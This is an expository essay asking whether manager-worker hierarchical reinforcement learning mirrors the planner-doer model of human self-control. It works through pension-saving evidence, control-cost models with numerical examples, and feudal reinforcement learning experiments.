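# Does Manager–Worker Reinforcement Learning Mirror the Planner–Doer Conflict of Self-Control?

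## The question and the basic ideas

Self-control problems arise when people act against plans they made and still endorse. Some economists model these problems as a conflict within the person between a far-sighted planner, which cares about the whole of life, and a short-sighted doer, which acts now and cares only or mainly about the present. Shefrin (2025) describes *An Economic Theory of Self-Control* (Thaler and Shefrin, 1981) as presenting the first formal economic model of this idea. Computer scientists, for other reasons, have built learning systems with two levels, a manager that sets goals and a worker that acts and earns reward for meeting them.

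Suppose an employee decides in January to pay more of her wages into her pension starting in April. When April comes, her wages, rent and prospects for old age are just what she expected, but she spends the money instead.

Suppose a delivery robot in an office building has a manager that sets the goal "go to the east door" and a worker that must turn that goal into wheel movements. The robot rolls down the corridor and stops at the west door.

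In both scenes, one part looks ahead and makes a plan, but the part that acts does something else. Is the same thing happening in the robot as in the employee, or are the two cases only similar on the surface?

Many real employees plan to save more but don't. Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2002), in *Defined Contribution Pensions*, surveyed staff at a large American food company in January 2001 and compared the 195 usable answers with the company's pension records up to April. Of every 100 respondents, 68 said they were saving too little, 24 of those 68 planned to raise their contributions in the next few months, and 3 of those 24 did. The researchers warn that the numbers are hard to interpret because it isn't clear exactly what people mean when they say they save too little or intend to save more. Their explanation is largely that people are passive and do whatever takes the least effort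 at the moment, which is usually nothing. The survey shows a wide gap between plans and action but doesn't establish its cause.

### Preference, discounting and time inconsistency

A preference is a ranking of options. Utility is a number that goes with each option, higher for the options that rank higher. If Ana would rather have tea than coffee, tea might get a 2 and coffee a 1, and an economist will predict that she takes the tea. Suppose she comes back with coffee. Perhaps she prefers coffee after all. Or perhaps she wanted tea and reached for the wrong jar. The cup in her hand is the same either way, but a clear label on the jar fixes the second problem and does nothing about the first. (Economists need not suppose any particular feeling behind the numbers, which is why one can ask about the preferences of a machine at all.)

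Most people also care about when they get things. Economics and machine learning both have the same standard way to express this, a discount factor, which is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies the value of a reward for each step of delay. In an example from Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the factor is 0.99, so a reward of 1 that arrives after 15 steps is worth 0.99 to the power 15, or about 0.86, and one that arrives after 17 steps is worth about 0.84. The factor also determines how far ahead it is useful to look. With steps of a tenth of a second, a factor of 0.95 corresponds to a horizon of roughly two seconds. At a factor of 0, only the immediate reward counts. Murphy calls such an agent "myopic", the word economists also use for the doer.

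A low discount factor makes someone impatient, but it doesn't make them change their mind as time passes. Suppose a person with a monthly discount factor of 0.9 can have $100 on some date or $150 a month later. On that date, they value the two options at $100 and $135. A year earlier, they value them at about $28 and $38. The extra year multiplies both values by the same number, so they prefer the larger sum at both times. With a factor of 0.6, they would prefer the smaller sum at both times. Someone with that factor saves very little, but they aren't breaking a plan, because they never planned to save.

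Reversals require a different pattern of discounting. Suppose a person applies no ordinary discounting but halves the value of anything that isn't immediate. A year ahead, neither the $100 nor the $150 is immediate, so the person values them at $50 and $75 and plans to wait for the $150. On the day, the $100 is immediate and keeps its full value, while the $150 is still valued at $75, so the person takes the $100. Reversing a plan when the moment comes, without any new information, is called time inconsistency. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Richard H. Thaler* (2017) gives an everyday example in which someone of 30 plans to start saving at 35 but no longer wants to at 35, because saving would mean consuming less right away. When Thaler asked people to choose between hypothetical payoffs at various dates, he found much steeper discounting between the present and the near future than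 between two later dates. Choices about hypothetical money are weak evidence alone, but many later studies found the same pattern.

A preference reversal is not by itself a failure of self-control. *An Economic Theory of Self-Control* (Shefrin and Thaler, 1978), the working paper behind the 1981 article, describes a man who at three in the afternoon prefers fish for dinner but at dinner time prefers meat. He knows his preference will change, but that alone gives him no reason to buy fish rather than meat. Buying fish is the sensible choice only if someone judges that the afternoon preference is the right one. In cases of weak self-control, the person himself makes that judgement. A diner who always orders too much once he smells the kitchen thinks that his earlier, calmer self was right.

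People who see themselves this way sometimes pay for commitment, which means removing options in advance so that they can't choose them later. Shefrin and Thaler's example is the Christmas club, a savings scheme that stayed popular through many years of paying no interest, even though an ordinary savings account seemed better in every respect. Its popularity is easier to explain as commitment than as a mistake in arithmetic, because someone who expects to want the money before Christmas has a use for an account that makes it hard to withdraw.

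### Reward, policy and learned value

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods by which a program learns from trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Reward is a number the program receives as it acts. The program's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each situation. Its learned value for a situation is its estimate of the total discounted reward that will follow.

Suppose the delivery robot receives a reward of 1 for reaching the east door and nothing anywhere else, with a discount factor of 0.99. By the arithmetic above, a spot 15 steps from the door is worth about 0.86 if the robot heads straight there. The robot has to learn this value from its own runs. If its estimate after a day of practice is 0.3, that estimate is wrong, and further runs will normally bring it closer to the correct value.

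Reward plays roughly the same role for the robot as utility does for the person, and Murphy treats the pursuit of reward as an instance of maximising expected utility. But economists infer a person's utility from the person's choices, and that inference is always open to dispute, whereas designers specify a robot's reward in advance. Anyone can compare the robot's behaviour with that specification and see where it falls short. "Error" therefore has a clearer meaning for the robot than for the person.

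After training, however, the robot acts on its policy and learned values, and the reward may no longer be present. These usually track the reward well enough that the difference doesn't matter.

### Why designers split a learner into levels

Murphy illustrates hierarchy with a trip from San Francisco to New York. The traveller first picks an airline, then a way to get to the airport, and only then moves any muscles. Nobody could plan the journey as a long string of muscle movements, and a program that learns one small action at a time has much the same problem. Hierarchical reinforcement learning gives the program larger units to choose among. In a branch called feudal reinforcement learning, a manager picks a goal and rewards a worker for reaching it. This reward is separate from the outside reward, which comes from the task itself.

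In their survey of the field, *Discovering Temporal Structure*, Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025) attribute the appeal to several practical gains. A program that pursues a goal such as "reach the stairs" for a while explores more of a building than one that picks a new movement at every instant. When a delivery fails, the mistake is easier to find among five stages than among five thousand wheel turns. A skill such as opening doors, once learned, can be reused in the next task. Planning in a few large steps instead of many small ones also takes less computation and gives errors in the program's model of the world fewer chances to accumulate.

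Adding a hierarchy has drawbacks. In principle, single actions can always express the best policy, so a hierarchy is never necessary, and designers who add one usually give up some final performance so that the program can learn from less experience. Finding a good division into subtasks can even take more data and computation than solving the problem directly. Klissarov and colleagues also describe a robot whose ready-made skill for opening doors fails on a stuck door because the skill does not include the unusual push and jiggle that the door needs. Murphy adds that when both levels learn at once, the worker's response to a given goal keeps changing as it improves, so the manager cannot easily distinguish the effect of a better goal from that of a better worker.

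These are real frictions between an upper and a lower level, but each can be fully described without assuming that the lower level has a different goal. The reason for the split also matters, because designers add a worker to make learning easier, while in the economists' account the planner starts with a doer already in place.

### The owner and the employee

Economists call the trouble that arises when one party acts on behalf of another the principal–agent problem. In the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' (2016) example, the principal is a company's owner and the agent is its chief executive, whose actions the owner cannot observe in detail. The problem arises when the two parties' interests differ and the principal cannot fully see what the agent does. UNSW's *what is contract theory and why it deserved a Nobel Prize* (2016) shows that an employer who could watch an employee perfectly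 would only have to reward work and punish shirking. Real employers often see only results, so they have to tie pay to results, which also depend on luck. If the employee wanted exactly what the employer wants, there would be little to solve, because the employee would need no watching.

Shefrin and Thaler use the example of a small bank to separate interests from ability. The bank's owner decides on loans using a scoring formula that predicts default and a personal interview. Interviews cost more, but the owner's judgement adds enough accuracy to pay for them. The owner then hires an employee who is exactly as good a judge of borrowers to take over the loans. It may now pay to drop the interviews and rely on the formula, because the employee does not keep the profits and so may become careless or lazy, or approve a loan to a friend. The cost of the arrangement is the difference between what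 the bank earns and what it would earn if everyone in it had the owner's objective.

An employee who fully shares the owner's interests but has less skill would also make bad loans, and the losses might look the same to the owner. Training would help this second employee but not the first, who already knows how to judge a loan.

Shefrin and Thaler used the bank as an analogy for a person, in which the planner corresponds to the owner and the doer to the skilled employee. The open question is which of the two employees the robot's worker resembles.

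### What turns on the answer

If the robot went to the west door by error, the remedy is more training or better goals. If its worker has a rival preference, the remedies are the same as for the bank owner and the saver: incentives that reward the desired act, rules that narrow the choice, or commitments that remove the tempting option beforehand. An engineer who mistakes an error for a rival preference will restrict a robot that only needed more training. The opposite mistake could be worse, because more training may only make the worker better at reaching what it was already pursuing.

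Research on pension saving shows how much the choice of remedy can matter. Choi and colleagues studied financial education seminars, which treat low saving as a gap in knowledge. Many attendees planned to change their saving but very few did, so the seminars had a modest effect at best. The researchers also studied three companies that began enrolling new staff in the pension plan automatically, while leaving them free to opt out. After six months, between 26 and 43 percent of employees hired before the change were in the plan, compared with between 86 and 96 percent of those hired afterwards.

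Ignorance, then, was probably not the main obstacle. It is less clear whether a rival preference was, because automatic enrolment would work equally well on people who give in to temptation every payday and people who never get round to the form. The two explanations may also overlap, since filling in a form takes effort today and brings a benefit decades later, which is the kind of trade a short-sighted doer turns down.

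The argument about the robot is more definite. A doer has its own preferences before the planner influences it, whereas a worker in the standard design has only the reward its manager assigns. If such a worker goes to the wrong door, it has learned badly or received a bad goal, and there is no rival preference to overcome. The main doubt is that training may leave a worker with lasting drives, which are tendencies to pursue some outcome even when the assigned goal no longer calls for it.

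## What the doer wants in planner–doer models

In the planner–doer model, the employee who spends her April wages is doing what one part of her, the doer, wants. Shefrin and Thaler specify the doer's wants first, then define the planner's aims in terms of them.

### A planner and a doer for every period

A planner–doer model divides a person's life into T periods, say 50 years. In each period t, a doer that exists only for that period chooses how much the person consumes, c_t. The doer's utility, Z_t(c_t), depends only on consumption in that period. It rises with every extra dollar, though by less each time, so the doer always wants more. One planner lasts through all T periods. Its utility, V(Z_1, Z_2, ..., Z_T), ranks whole lives by how well each period's doer fares. The planner consumes nothing itself, so if it objects to a spending spree at 30, it does so on behalf of the doer at 70.

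The doers' wants conflict because the doers share one budget. Consumption over all T periods cannot exceed lifetime income, Y. Shefrin and Thaler leave out interest and let the person borrow freely against future pay, so an unrestrained first doer would spend all of Y in the first period. Someone earning $40,000 a year for 50 years would spend $2 million in the first year and nothing after that. Nobody behaves this way, but the case shows the impulse the planner has to restrain.

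Like the bank's skilled employee, the first doer isn't making a mistake. Explaining old age or compound interest to it would not change what it does, because both concern periods that do not enter Z_1.

The assumption that doers are completely selfish is only a convenience. Shefrin and Thaler note that doers could care somewhat about one another. The theory requires only that a doer give current consumption relatively more weight than the planner does.

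### Rules and guilt

The doer in each period directly controls spending, so the planner can influence spending only through the doer. One way is to impose a rule that limits the doer's options. An annuity that pays out a fixed amount each year is a strict rule, and a ban on borrowing is a looser one. Under the ban, a doer who earns $40,000 and has no savings spends $40,000 instead of $2 million, though it would still prefer to spend the $2 million.

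The other instrument changes the doer's utility. Shefrin and Thaler add a parameter, θ, to the doer's utility function, which they suggest thinking of as guilt. At θ = 0 the doer has its baseline utility, which reflects what it wants before the planner influences it. As θ rises, the doer enjoys any given amount of consumption less and finds a further dollar of it less appealing, until at some amount it wants no more. For example, a man who has taught himself to feel bad about restaurant bills stops after one course and enjoys it less than he otherwise would.

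Shefrin and Thaler assume that the planner cannot make the doer satisfied sooner and keep it just as happy. Guilt therefore always lowers Z_t, and through it the planner's utility V. This loss is a control cost, which is what the planner gives up to make the doer act against its baseline utility. The planner raises θ until the loss to the current doer equals the gain to later doers, who have more money left and need less guilt.

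Once the planner has set θ, the doer maximises the resulting utility function and never disobeys. The conflict lies in the utility lost by changing what the doer wants.

A strict rule avoids that loss, because θ can stay at zero. But strict rules usually need someone else to enforce them, which can be expensive, and nobody can list every legitimate exception in advance. People therefore mix rules with incentives, which must bring rewards soon to influence a doer. Shefrin and Thaler mention college basketball players who signed professional contracts and asked for a clause paying them a large bonus, $10,000, as soon as they graduated. Otherwise, they would have begun to benefit from a degree only after their basketball careers ended.

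Perhaps people adopt saving rules just to spare themselves the trouble of deciding. Shefrin and Thaler reply that people would then expect to save about as much with a rule as without one, whereas people who join saving plans expect to save more. Has anyone, they ask, ever joined a Christmas club because he always had too much saved up for presents? The joke makes a useful point about error. Slips in arithmetic would leave some people with too much money in December and others with too little, but a doer pushes in one direction. (Inertia can push in one direction too, as the pension forms showed, so a consistent shortfall doesn't prove that a doer is at work.)

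Shefrin and Thaler also look for evidence in pensions. If a compulsory pension helps people save more than they would alone, they should not cut their other saving by the full amount of the pension contribution. In a 1974 reanalysis of a survey of Consumers Union members, the economist Alicia Munnell found results that fit the model. People with pensions saved less in other forms, but the difference was under one percent of income and too small to distinguish from zero. The test is weak, though, because people who like saving may choose employers that offer pensions, and because standard theory, as Shefrin and Thaler admit, makes no clear prediction to compare with theirs.

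### Conflict at a single moment

Economists had a model of broken plans before the planner–doer model. In the mid-1950s Robert Strotz analysed time inconsistency and compared a person over time to a family of brothers who share an estate. Each year the oldest brother divides the proceeds and then dies, and the next oldest takes over. Each brother cares somewhat about the others, but the oldest one alive decides.

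Shefrin and Thaler read Strotz's model as a system of doers with no planner. Strotz's person has a single set of preferences at any moment and acts on it. A dieter who eats cake at eight in the evening prefers cake at that time, and the self who objected at three in the afternoon is no longer in charge. The model can explain commitment, since the afternoon self can empty the fridge, but it can't explain willpower at eight o'clock, because the only self present then wants the cake.

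Shefrin and Thaler restore the struggle by borrowing a premise from Donald McIntosh's 1969 book on the foundations of human society. McIntosh held that self-control is a paradox unless the psyche contains "more than one energy system" and these systems are partly independent. He also distinguished discontinuous purposes, which are wanting different things at different times, from incoherent purposes, which are wanting conflicting things at the same time. Strotz's person has discontinuous purposes. Shefrin and Thaler's person also has incoherent ones, because the planner and the doer are both present at eight o'clock, and the planner uses guilt to influence the doer.

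McIntosh's premise is about what the idea of self-control presupposes, and it isn't evidence that people contain two systems. One could reply that a single person can both want cake and weigh that desire against a diet. Much of the later theory is compatible with that reply.

### The same tastes with a different horizon

Shefrin and Thaler left the functions Z and V general and applied them only to saving. *A Dual Self Model of Impulse Control* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2006) presents a version that covers other decisions and is precise enough to solve. Its long-run self is the planner and its short-run selves are the doers.

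Their main assumption is that the planner and the doer have the same tastes within a period. A glass of wine tonight, for example, is worth as much to one as to the other. The two differ only in how much weight they give the future. The doer gives it none, so its discount factor is 0.

In each period, the planner first decides how much self-control to exert, which amounts to choosing the doer's utility function. Any choice other than the baseline function lowers utility for both. The doer then takes the action its utility function ranks highest. The control cost of an action is the smallest loss of utility that will get the doer to choose it. In the simplest version, this cost is a constant, g, times the difference in baseline utility between the doer's favourite option and the one it takes. If the doer's baseline utility is 5 for cake and 3 for fruit, the control cost of taking the fruit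 is 2g.

Formally, this is a game between the planner and a sequence of doers. Such games can be hard to solve, but this one is easy because each doer acts only once, after seeing the planner's move, and has no stake in what happens next. It therefore has no reason to bargain or to guess the planner's future moves. The planner can predict the response to every move it might make, so in effect it chooses the doer's action, knowing the control cost of each option. Fudenberg and Levine prove that, under mild conditions, the outcomes of the game are the same as the solutions to a single decision problem, which is to maximise the discounted sum of baseline utility minus control cost.

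Self-control may be harder or easier depending on what else a person is doing. Fudenberg and Levine draw on a 1999 experiment in which Baba Shiv and Alexander Fedorikhin asked people to memorise a number and then choose between chocolate cake and fruit salad. Of those memorising two digits, 41 percent chose the cake, compared with 63 percent of those memorising seven. When people saw photographs instead of real desserts, the figures were 42 and 45 percent. Fudenberg and Levine explain the result by proposing that memorising uses up mental resources that self-control also needs. Careless choosing alone wouldn't produce this pattern, since random picks would pull the share towards 50 percent and not past it. But the experiment can't show that self-control became harder, because people with more to remember might instead have found the cake more attractive.

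### A saver with 100 to spend

Suppose a saver has 100 to spend over two periods, with no interest. Utility in each period is ln c, where c is spending in that period, and the planner doesn't discount the second period. If there were no doer to control, the best plan would be to spend 50 in each period, because an extra unit of spending adds more utility in whichever period has less.

The first doer wants to spend all 100. If the planner holds it to c_1, the control cost is g times (ln 100 − ln c_1). The second doer needs no control, since there is no later period to protect. The planner therefore maximises

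ln c_1 + ln(100 − c_1) − g(ln 100 − ln c_1).

Spending a little more in the first period adds utility at the rate (1 + g)/c_1, partly through enjoyment and partly by lowering the control cost. It reduces second-period utility at the rate 1/(100 − c_1). Setting these rates equal gives c_1 = 100(1 + g)/(2 + g).

| g | First-period spending | Control cost | Planner's total | Most the saver would give up for a lock |
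|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 0 | 7.82 | 0 |
| 1 | 66.7 | 0.41 | 7.30 | 23 |
| 2 | 75 | 0.58 | 6.96 | 35 |

At g = 1 the planner could still insist on the even split, but the control required would subtract 0.69 and leave a total of 7.13, less than the 7.30 it gets by letting the doer have 66.7. The planner therefore chooses to allow some overspending so that it has to restrain the doer less.

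Suppose that, before the first period begins, the saver puts 50 into an account that stays shut until the second period. The first doer still wants everything within reach, but that is now only 50. The planner has nothing to resist, so the control cost is zero and the total returns to 7.82. The lock changes neither the doer's tastes nor the value of g. The last column of the table converts the gain into money. At g = 1, an even split of 77 with a lock is as good as 100 without one, so she would give up as much as 23 for the lock, which makes a Christmas club well worth joining even if it pays no interest.

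She gives up nothing by arranging the lock, because she can't spend anything that day. That day's doer is indifferent, since it gets the same utility whether or not she arranges it. Fudenberg and Levine assume that the planner can sway an indifferent doer with a negligible loss of utility.

They use the same idea in a longer model in which a person decides at the bank how much cash to take to a nightclub. If there are no surprises, she spends exactly what she would have spent with no self-control problem, because the planner rations the cash in advance. The doer affects her spending again when there is a surprise. If she finds a small amount of money at the nightclub, she spends all of it, but she saves most of it if it turns up in her bank account instead. For someone carrying $300, an unexpected $105 counts as small if g is at least 0.35.

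People might also carry little cash because they fear theft, but that would give them no reason to treat a windfall at the nightclub differently from one at the bank. A harder problem, which Fudenberg and Levine acknowledge, is that nobody can consume banknotes, so it isn't clear why money should tempt a doer the way food does.

The person described earlier, who halves the value of anything that isn't immediate, would maximise ln c_1 + ½ ln(100 − c_1) and spend 66.7 in the first period, the same as the saver at g = 1. Fudenberg and Levine find the same match in the nightclub example, where a control cost of g leads to the same choices as multiplying the value of the future by 1/(1 + g). But the two people value a lock differently. The saver with a doer would give up about 23 of her 100 for it. The person who only discounts the future has no control cost, so looking ahead, she loses only from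 the uneven split and would give up about 6.

### A doer that looks a little way ahead

If the doer cares only about the current period, the length of a period matters a great deal. In the 2006 model, a commitment made one period before the temptation can be very valuable, but one made in the same period is worthless, whether a period lasts a month or a minute. Fudenberg and Levine (2012), in *Timing and Self-Control*, treat this as a defect.

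They also point to survey data from the psychologists Joel Myerson and Leonard Green, who asked people how much hypothetical money now would be as good as $1,000 after various delays. The answers imply an interest rate of 132 percent for the first week, 82 percent for the rest of the first month, about 41 percent over the next five months, and below 7 percent for delays between 10 and 25 years. If the doer ignored the future entirely, the rate would drop sharply once, after the first period, and then stay constant.

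In the revised model, the doer discounts the future more heavily than the planner but does not ignore it. If the planner's discount factor is δ, the doer's is δ times μ, where μ is at least 0 and less than 1. Setting μ to 0 restores the fully myopic doer. As μ approaches 1, the two want nearly the same thing and the planner has little reason to exert control. The control cost now depends on how the doer's best prospect from the current period onwards compares with the prospect the planner leaves it. The doer judges this best prospect naively, expecting no self-control in the future.

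In the saver example, suppose the first doer gives the second period half the weight of the first. Left alone, it would spend 66.7 instead of 100, and at g = 1 the planner holds it to 57.1. The lock now has a small cost, about 0.04, because a doer of this kind in charge on the day before already wants some of the coming overspending and has to be overruled. The benefit of the lock falls from 0.52 with a fully myopic doer to less than 0.01. The conflict is therefore a matter of degree, and when the planner and doer have the same tastes, its size depends on how far apart their discount factors are and on how much control costs.

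A doer that lasts for several periods could also, in principle, refuse to follow the planner's plan in order to get a better one. Fudenberg and Levine (2012), in *Supplement to "Timing and Self-Control"*, note that if the planner cannot commit itself for as long as the doer lasts, the game has further equilibria in which the doer follows a plan other than the one the planner suggests. They set these equilibria aside because they conceive of the doer as passive and strategically naive, even though it wants something different from the planner in these models. They call the planner "completely benevolent" because its payoff is the discounted sum of the doers' utilities.

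The supplement also shows why people don't go out of their way to avoid every temptation. Consider a householder who can arrange to be out when a salesman calls. If the offer is poor, refusing it at the door takes little effort. If it is very good, the planner wants to accept it too. Arranging to be out is worthwhile only when the offer falls between these extremes. Fudenberg and Levine compare this with a field experiment on charity collectors by Stefano DellaVigna and colleagues. About a quarter of householders avoided the collector when they had the option, and nearly a third did so when they only had to tick a "Do Not Disturb" box. Avoidance rose as it became easier, as the model predicts. The experiment didn't vary how tempting the request was, so it didn't test the prediction that people avoid only middling temptations.

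### One self or two

Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer reached a similar theory in 2001 without mentioning selves. They began with one person's preferences over menus and asked what follows if that person sometimes prefers a shorter menu. Shefrin (2025), in *Changing Utility Functions and Two-System Economic Models*, sets out their result: the value of a menu is the highest value, among its options x, of

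u(x) − [the largest v on the menu − v(x)].

Here u measures how good an option is apart from temptation, and v measures how tempting it is. Suppose salad has a u of 10 and a v of 1, while cake has a u of 6 and a v of 3. On a menu with both, salad is worth 10 − (3 − 1) = 8 and cake is worth 6, so the person chooses salad. A menu with only salad is worth 10, so the person would pay to have the cake taken off the menu even though they would not eat it.

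The bracketed term is effectively a control cost. Bénabou and Pycia (2002), in *Dynamic inconsistency and self-control*, showed that Gul and Pesendorfer's result can be rewritten as a costly conflict between a planner and a doer. The theory is more general than Fudenberg and Levine's in one respect, because v need not be the utility function the person uses to evaluate the choice. The doer can therefore have different tastes from the planner as well as a short horizon.

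If the same choices fit both a person with two selves and a person with one self who prefers short menus, we can't tell from the choices how many selves there are. Both pairs of authors accept this. Shefrin and Thaler say that people behave "as if" they had two sets of preferences. Fudenberg and Levine find talk of selves suggestive but add that their model could equally describe a single self whose behaviour comes from two interacting subsystems. The economist Thomas Schelling, quoted on the psychologist George Ainslie's website, Picoeconomics, was similarly careful when he wrote that people sometimes behave as if they had two selves, one wanting clean lungs and the other adoring tobacco.

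Other versions are based more closely on the brain. In *The Brain as a Hierarchical Organization*, Brocas and Carrillo (2008) model two brain systems with different information and different time horizons. The uninformed system cannot set the right amount of consumption directly, so it ties consumption to labour. In the working-paper version, Brocas and Carrillo (2006) state the rule as "work more today if you want to consume more today". When the conflict comes from biased motivation instead of a short horizon, the best rule is a cap on consumption. The problem is closer to the one between an owner and an employee, because the planner must deal with hidden information as well as different wants.

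Shefrin places the urge to consume in the brain's limbic system and the effort to resist it in the prefrontal cortex. Unlike Fudenberg and Levine, he has the planner and doer disagree about the present as well as the future, because the doer feels a stronger pull towards spending another dollar today than the planner thinks that spending is worth. Fudenberg and Levine also cite brain scans, though they call their model only a crude fit to the brain's structure. Scans that show different regions active in impulsive and patient choices give some support for two systems, but they don't show that either region has a utility function.

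The argument about rival preferences does not depend on whether the doer is a brain system or a term in an equation. In either case, because the doer has its own baseline utility, controlling it lowers the planner's utility, and the planner has a reason to give something up for a commitment device. If the doer were indifferent among all its options, the planner in Fudenberg and Levine's model could direct it with negligible loss.

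## How a manager sets its worker's reward

Unlike a doer, the worker in the simplest manager–worker systems starts with no baseline utility and gets all its reward from the manager. *Feudal Reinforcement Learning*, which Dayan and Hinton presented in 1992, describes an extreme form of this arrangement, and most later manager–worker systems are variations on it.

### Absolute power

Dayan and Hinton modelled their system on a feudal estate, where each lord commands the people below him and answers to someone above. Each manager has complete control over its workers' tasks, rewards and punishments. There can be many levels, so a manager in the middle is also a worker for the manager above it. Only the lowest level acts in the world.

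In the program, a command is an extra input to the worker's policy, and at first it means nothing. Suppose a manager rewards the worker for leaving a room by the west side under command 3. An untrained worker moves at random whatever the command, so it sometimes leaves by the west side under command 3 and receives a reward. After enough of these rewards, command 3 reliably makes the worker move west. Dayan and Hinton take the command's meaning to be only this influence on the worker's choices.

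Under reward hiding, one of the system's two principles, a manager rewards its worker for following instructions, whether or not this helps the manager. Suppose a manager tells its worker to take a parcel to room 4 when the customer is in room 5. The worker gets its full reward for taking it to room 4, even though the manager gets none. If the worker goes to room 5 by mistake, it completes the delivery but gets no reward.

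Early in training, the manager's goals are mostly bad. If the worker's reward depended on successful deliveries, it would hardly ever receive any, and it would go unrewarded whenever the manager made a mistake. With reward hiding, the worker is rewarded for reaching the room the manager chose, so it can become good at reaching rooms before the system has delivered a single parcel.

The other principle, information hiding, works in both directions. A worker has no information about its manager's larger task, and the manager doesn't receive the details of how the worker carries out a command. The manager needs only to be told whether the worker completed the task and roughly what that took. Each level therefore has much less to learn, but the worker misses some shortcuts it could take if it had information about the larger task. Dayan and Hinton accept this loss because a worker with all the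 information would face a problem as large as the original one, and there would be no point in dividing it.

A feudal manager, like the owner in the principal–agent problem, observes little of how its worker acts. But the worker's reward depends only on completing the task, so being unobserved doesn't increase it.

### A maze with five commands

Dayan and Hinton tried the system on a maze, a square grid with a U-shaped barrier and a goal in an unknown place. They divided the grid into quarters, then each quarter into quarters, and so on down to single squares. An 8-by-8 maze, for example, has 4 quarters, 16 blocks and 64 squares. They assigned managers to the areas at each level.

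Most managers can give the level below five commands. Four are to move the agent into the neighbouring area to the north, south, east or west. The fifth, written as an asterisk, is to search for the goal inside the current area. At the top level, the only command is to search, since there is no other area to move to. At the bottom, only the four moves are available, because there is nothing smaller than a square to search.

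Suppose the agent is in the north-east quarter and the order from above is "west". The manager of that quarter has to get the agent across the quarter's western edge by giving commands to the blocks inside it. If the agent drifts across the southern edge instead, the manager has failed, even if the goal is there.

The managers learn by Q-learning, a standard method that keeps a learned value for each action in each situation and adjusts it after every attempt. Here the actions are commands, and the situation includes the order from above and the agent's location. When the agent crosses from one area to another, the manager updates its values according to the length of the path, but only if the managers at all lower levels had ordered that crossing. Dayan and Hinton call this learning from the "honest labour" of the workers. If a manager orders west and the agent goes south, the result is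 poor evidence about the value of ordering west.

"Feudal Reinforcement Learning" compares the feudal system with ordinary Q-learning, which has a single level, on a 32-by-32 maze. It measures how many steps the agent took to reach the goal as learning went on, averaged over all the test locations. The feudal system was slower at first. The upper levels learned nothing from the many moves that didn't carry out a command, and the system also had to learn not to order impossible moves or searches in the wrong places. After a while, it learned much faster than ordinary Q-learning because a single high-level command could send the agent to a distant region without having it explore every square on the way. Tests on mazes of other sizes suggested that this advantage appears sooner on more complex tasks.

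After the goal was moved, the feudal system again started slowly and pulled ahead later. It had already learned how to get from one area to another, including by routes it had never needed for the first goal, whereas ordinary Q-learning had learned only how to reach the old one. But the feudal system kept searching the old location for some time. More experience corrected this, as one would expect if the learned values were simply out of date, though an observer might take the continued searching for a stubborn attachment to the place.

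Dayan and Hinton made little effort to tune either system and advise caution in interpreting the results, so the experiment is better evidence that the scheme can work than of how large its advantage is. The scheme also has drawbacks that tuning would not remove. Because of how Dayan and Hinton had divided the maze, the trained agent tended to go north at one square where south was better. Each worker also had to learn to obey every command its manager could give, including those that no sensible manager would use. This extra learning is useful mainly when tasks change.

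### Rewarding a worker by distance

A robot with legs needs finer instructions than the five commands that are enough for a grid. The manager's goal is now usually a set of numbers describing where the worker should end up. *Data-Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Nachum, Lee and colleagues, 2018) presented a version that much later work has followed.

Every k steps, the manager looks at the current state, s_0, and chooses a goal, g, which is the change in state that it asks for. The target is therefore s_0 + g. After each step i, the worker receives the assigned reward

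r_i = −‖s_0 + g − s_i‖,

where s_i is the state it has reached and the double bars stand for straight-line distance. The reward is zero at the target and more negative further away. The manager learns from the outside reward, added up over the k steps. The worker can therefore start learning straight away, because nearly every movement changes its distance from the target, even if the outside reward is still zero.

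Suppose the delivery robot is at (2, 1), meaning two metres east and one metre north of one corner of the building. It moves one metre per step, and k is 3. The manager sets the goal (3, 0), or three metres east, so the target is (5, 1). The parcel is for a desk at (3, 2), but the manager hasn't learned this yet. The outside reward is 1 for reaching the desk and 0 otherwise.

| | Obedient run: position | Obedient run: assigned reward | Stray run: position | Stray run: assigned reward |
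|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | (3, 1) | −2 | (3, 1) | −2 |
| Step 2 | (4, 1) | −1 | (3, 2) | −2.24 |
| Step 3 | (5, 1) | 0 | (4, 2) | −1.41 |
| Worker's total | | −3 | | −5.65 |
| Manager's total | | 0 | | 1 |

In the stray run, the robot passes the desk at the second step and delivers the parcel. The manager receives 1, but the worker does worse than if it had gone straight to the empty spot at (5, 1). If training continues with this goal, the worker will become less likely to visit the desk.

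The manager can correct this by choosing a different goal. After trying enough goals, it can learn that (1, 1) brings in the outside reward. That goal puts the target on the desk, so the worker now gets its highest total reward, −1, by going there in two steps and staying. The worker needs no other incentive, because it still reduces its distance from whatever target it has.

Dayan and Hinton's managers in the maze ignored runs in which the worker did not do as it was told. Nachum and colleagues' manager instead keeps the outside reward from such runs, and adjusts its records as the worker's behaviour changes.

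The designer chooses the formula for the worker's reward. In feudal Q-learning, the commands and their rewards are set before learning starts (Kaelbling, Littman and Moore, 1996, *Reinforcement Learning: A Survey*). A manager can therefore choose any target, but it can't reward the worker for speed, for example, unless the designer has provided for that.

### Paying for the wrong landmark

*Feudal Multi-Agent Hierarchies for Cooperative Reinforcement Learning* (Ahilan and Dayan, 2019) applied reward hiding to separate agents that act at the same time. In one test, a speaker can see which of 12 coloured landmarks is correct but can't move, and a listener can move but doesn't know where to go. In the original task, both agents earn more reward the closer the listener gets to the correct landmark. Ahilan and Dayan made the speaker a manager and the listener its worker. The listener then earned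 reward for approaching whichever landmark the speaker chose, even a wrong one, while the speaker's reward still depended on how close the listener got to the correct one.

Ahilan and Dayan first trained the listener alone for 10,000 episodes, during which the untrained speaker chose landmarks roughly evenly. By the end of training, the speaker chose the correct landmark every time. The pair did much better than pairs trained by two other methods that rewarded the agents for their shared result. Reward hiding may not explain the whole gain, since they also trained the listener first and made the speaker hold each message for eight steps.

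Ahilan and Dayan say the speaker has to solve the principal–agent problem. The problem is unusually mild here because the speaker's message defines what the listener is rewarded for, so the speaker only has to work out which message to send. The bank owner in Shefrin and Thaler's example has trouble with loans to friends because the owner lacks this power.

### Where the family stands now

Klissarov and colleagues review more than a dozen ways for a program to discover useful subtasks, many of which have no manager in Dayan and Hinton's sense. The distance reward is still common in the feudal branch. *From Connectivity to Rewards* (2026) presents it as background, in a version where g is the target itself instead of a change in state. Klissarov and colleagues also describe Director, a 2022 system that combines a feudal hierarchy with a learned model of the world. The model can turn the manager's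 goals into pictures, so a person can see what the worker is supposed to bring about.

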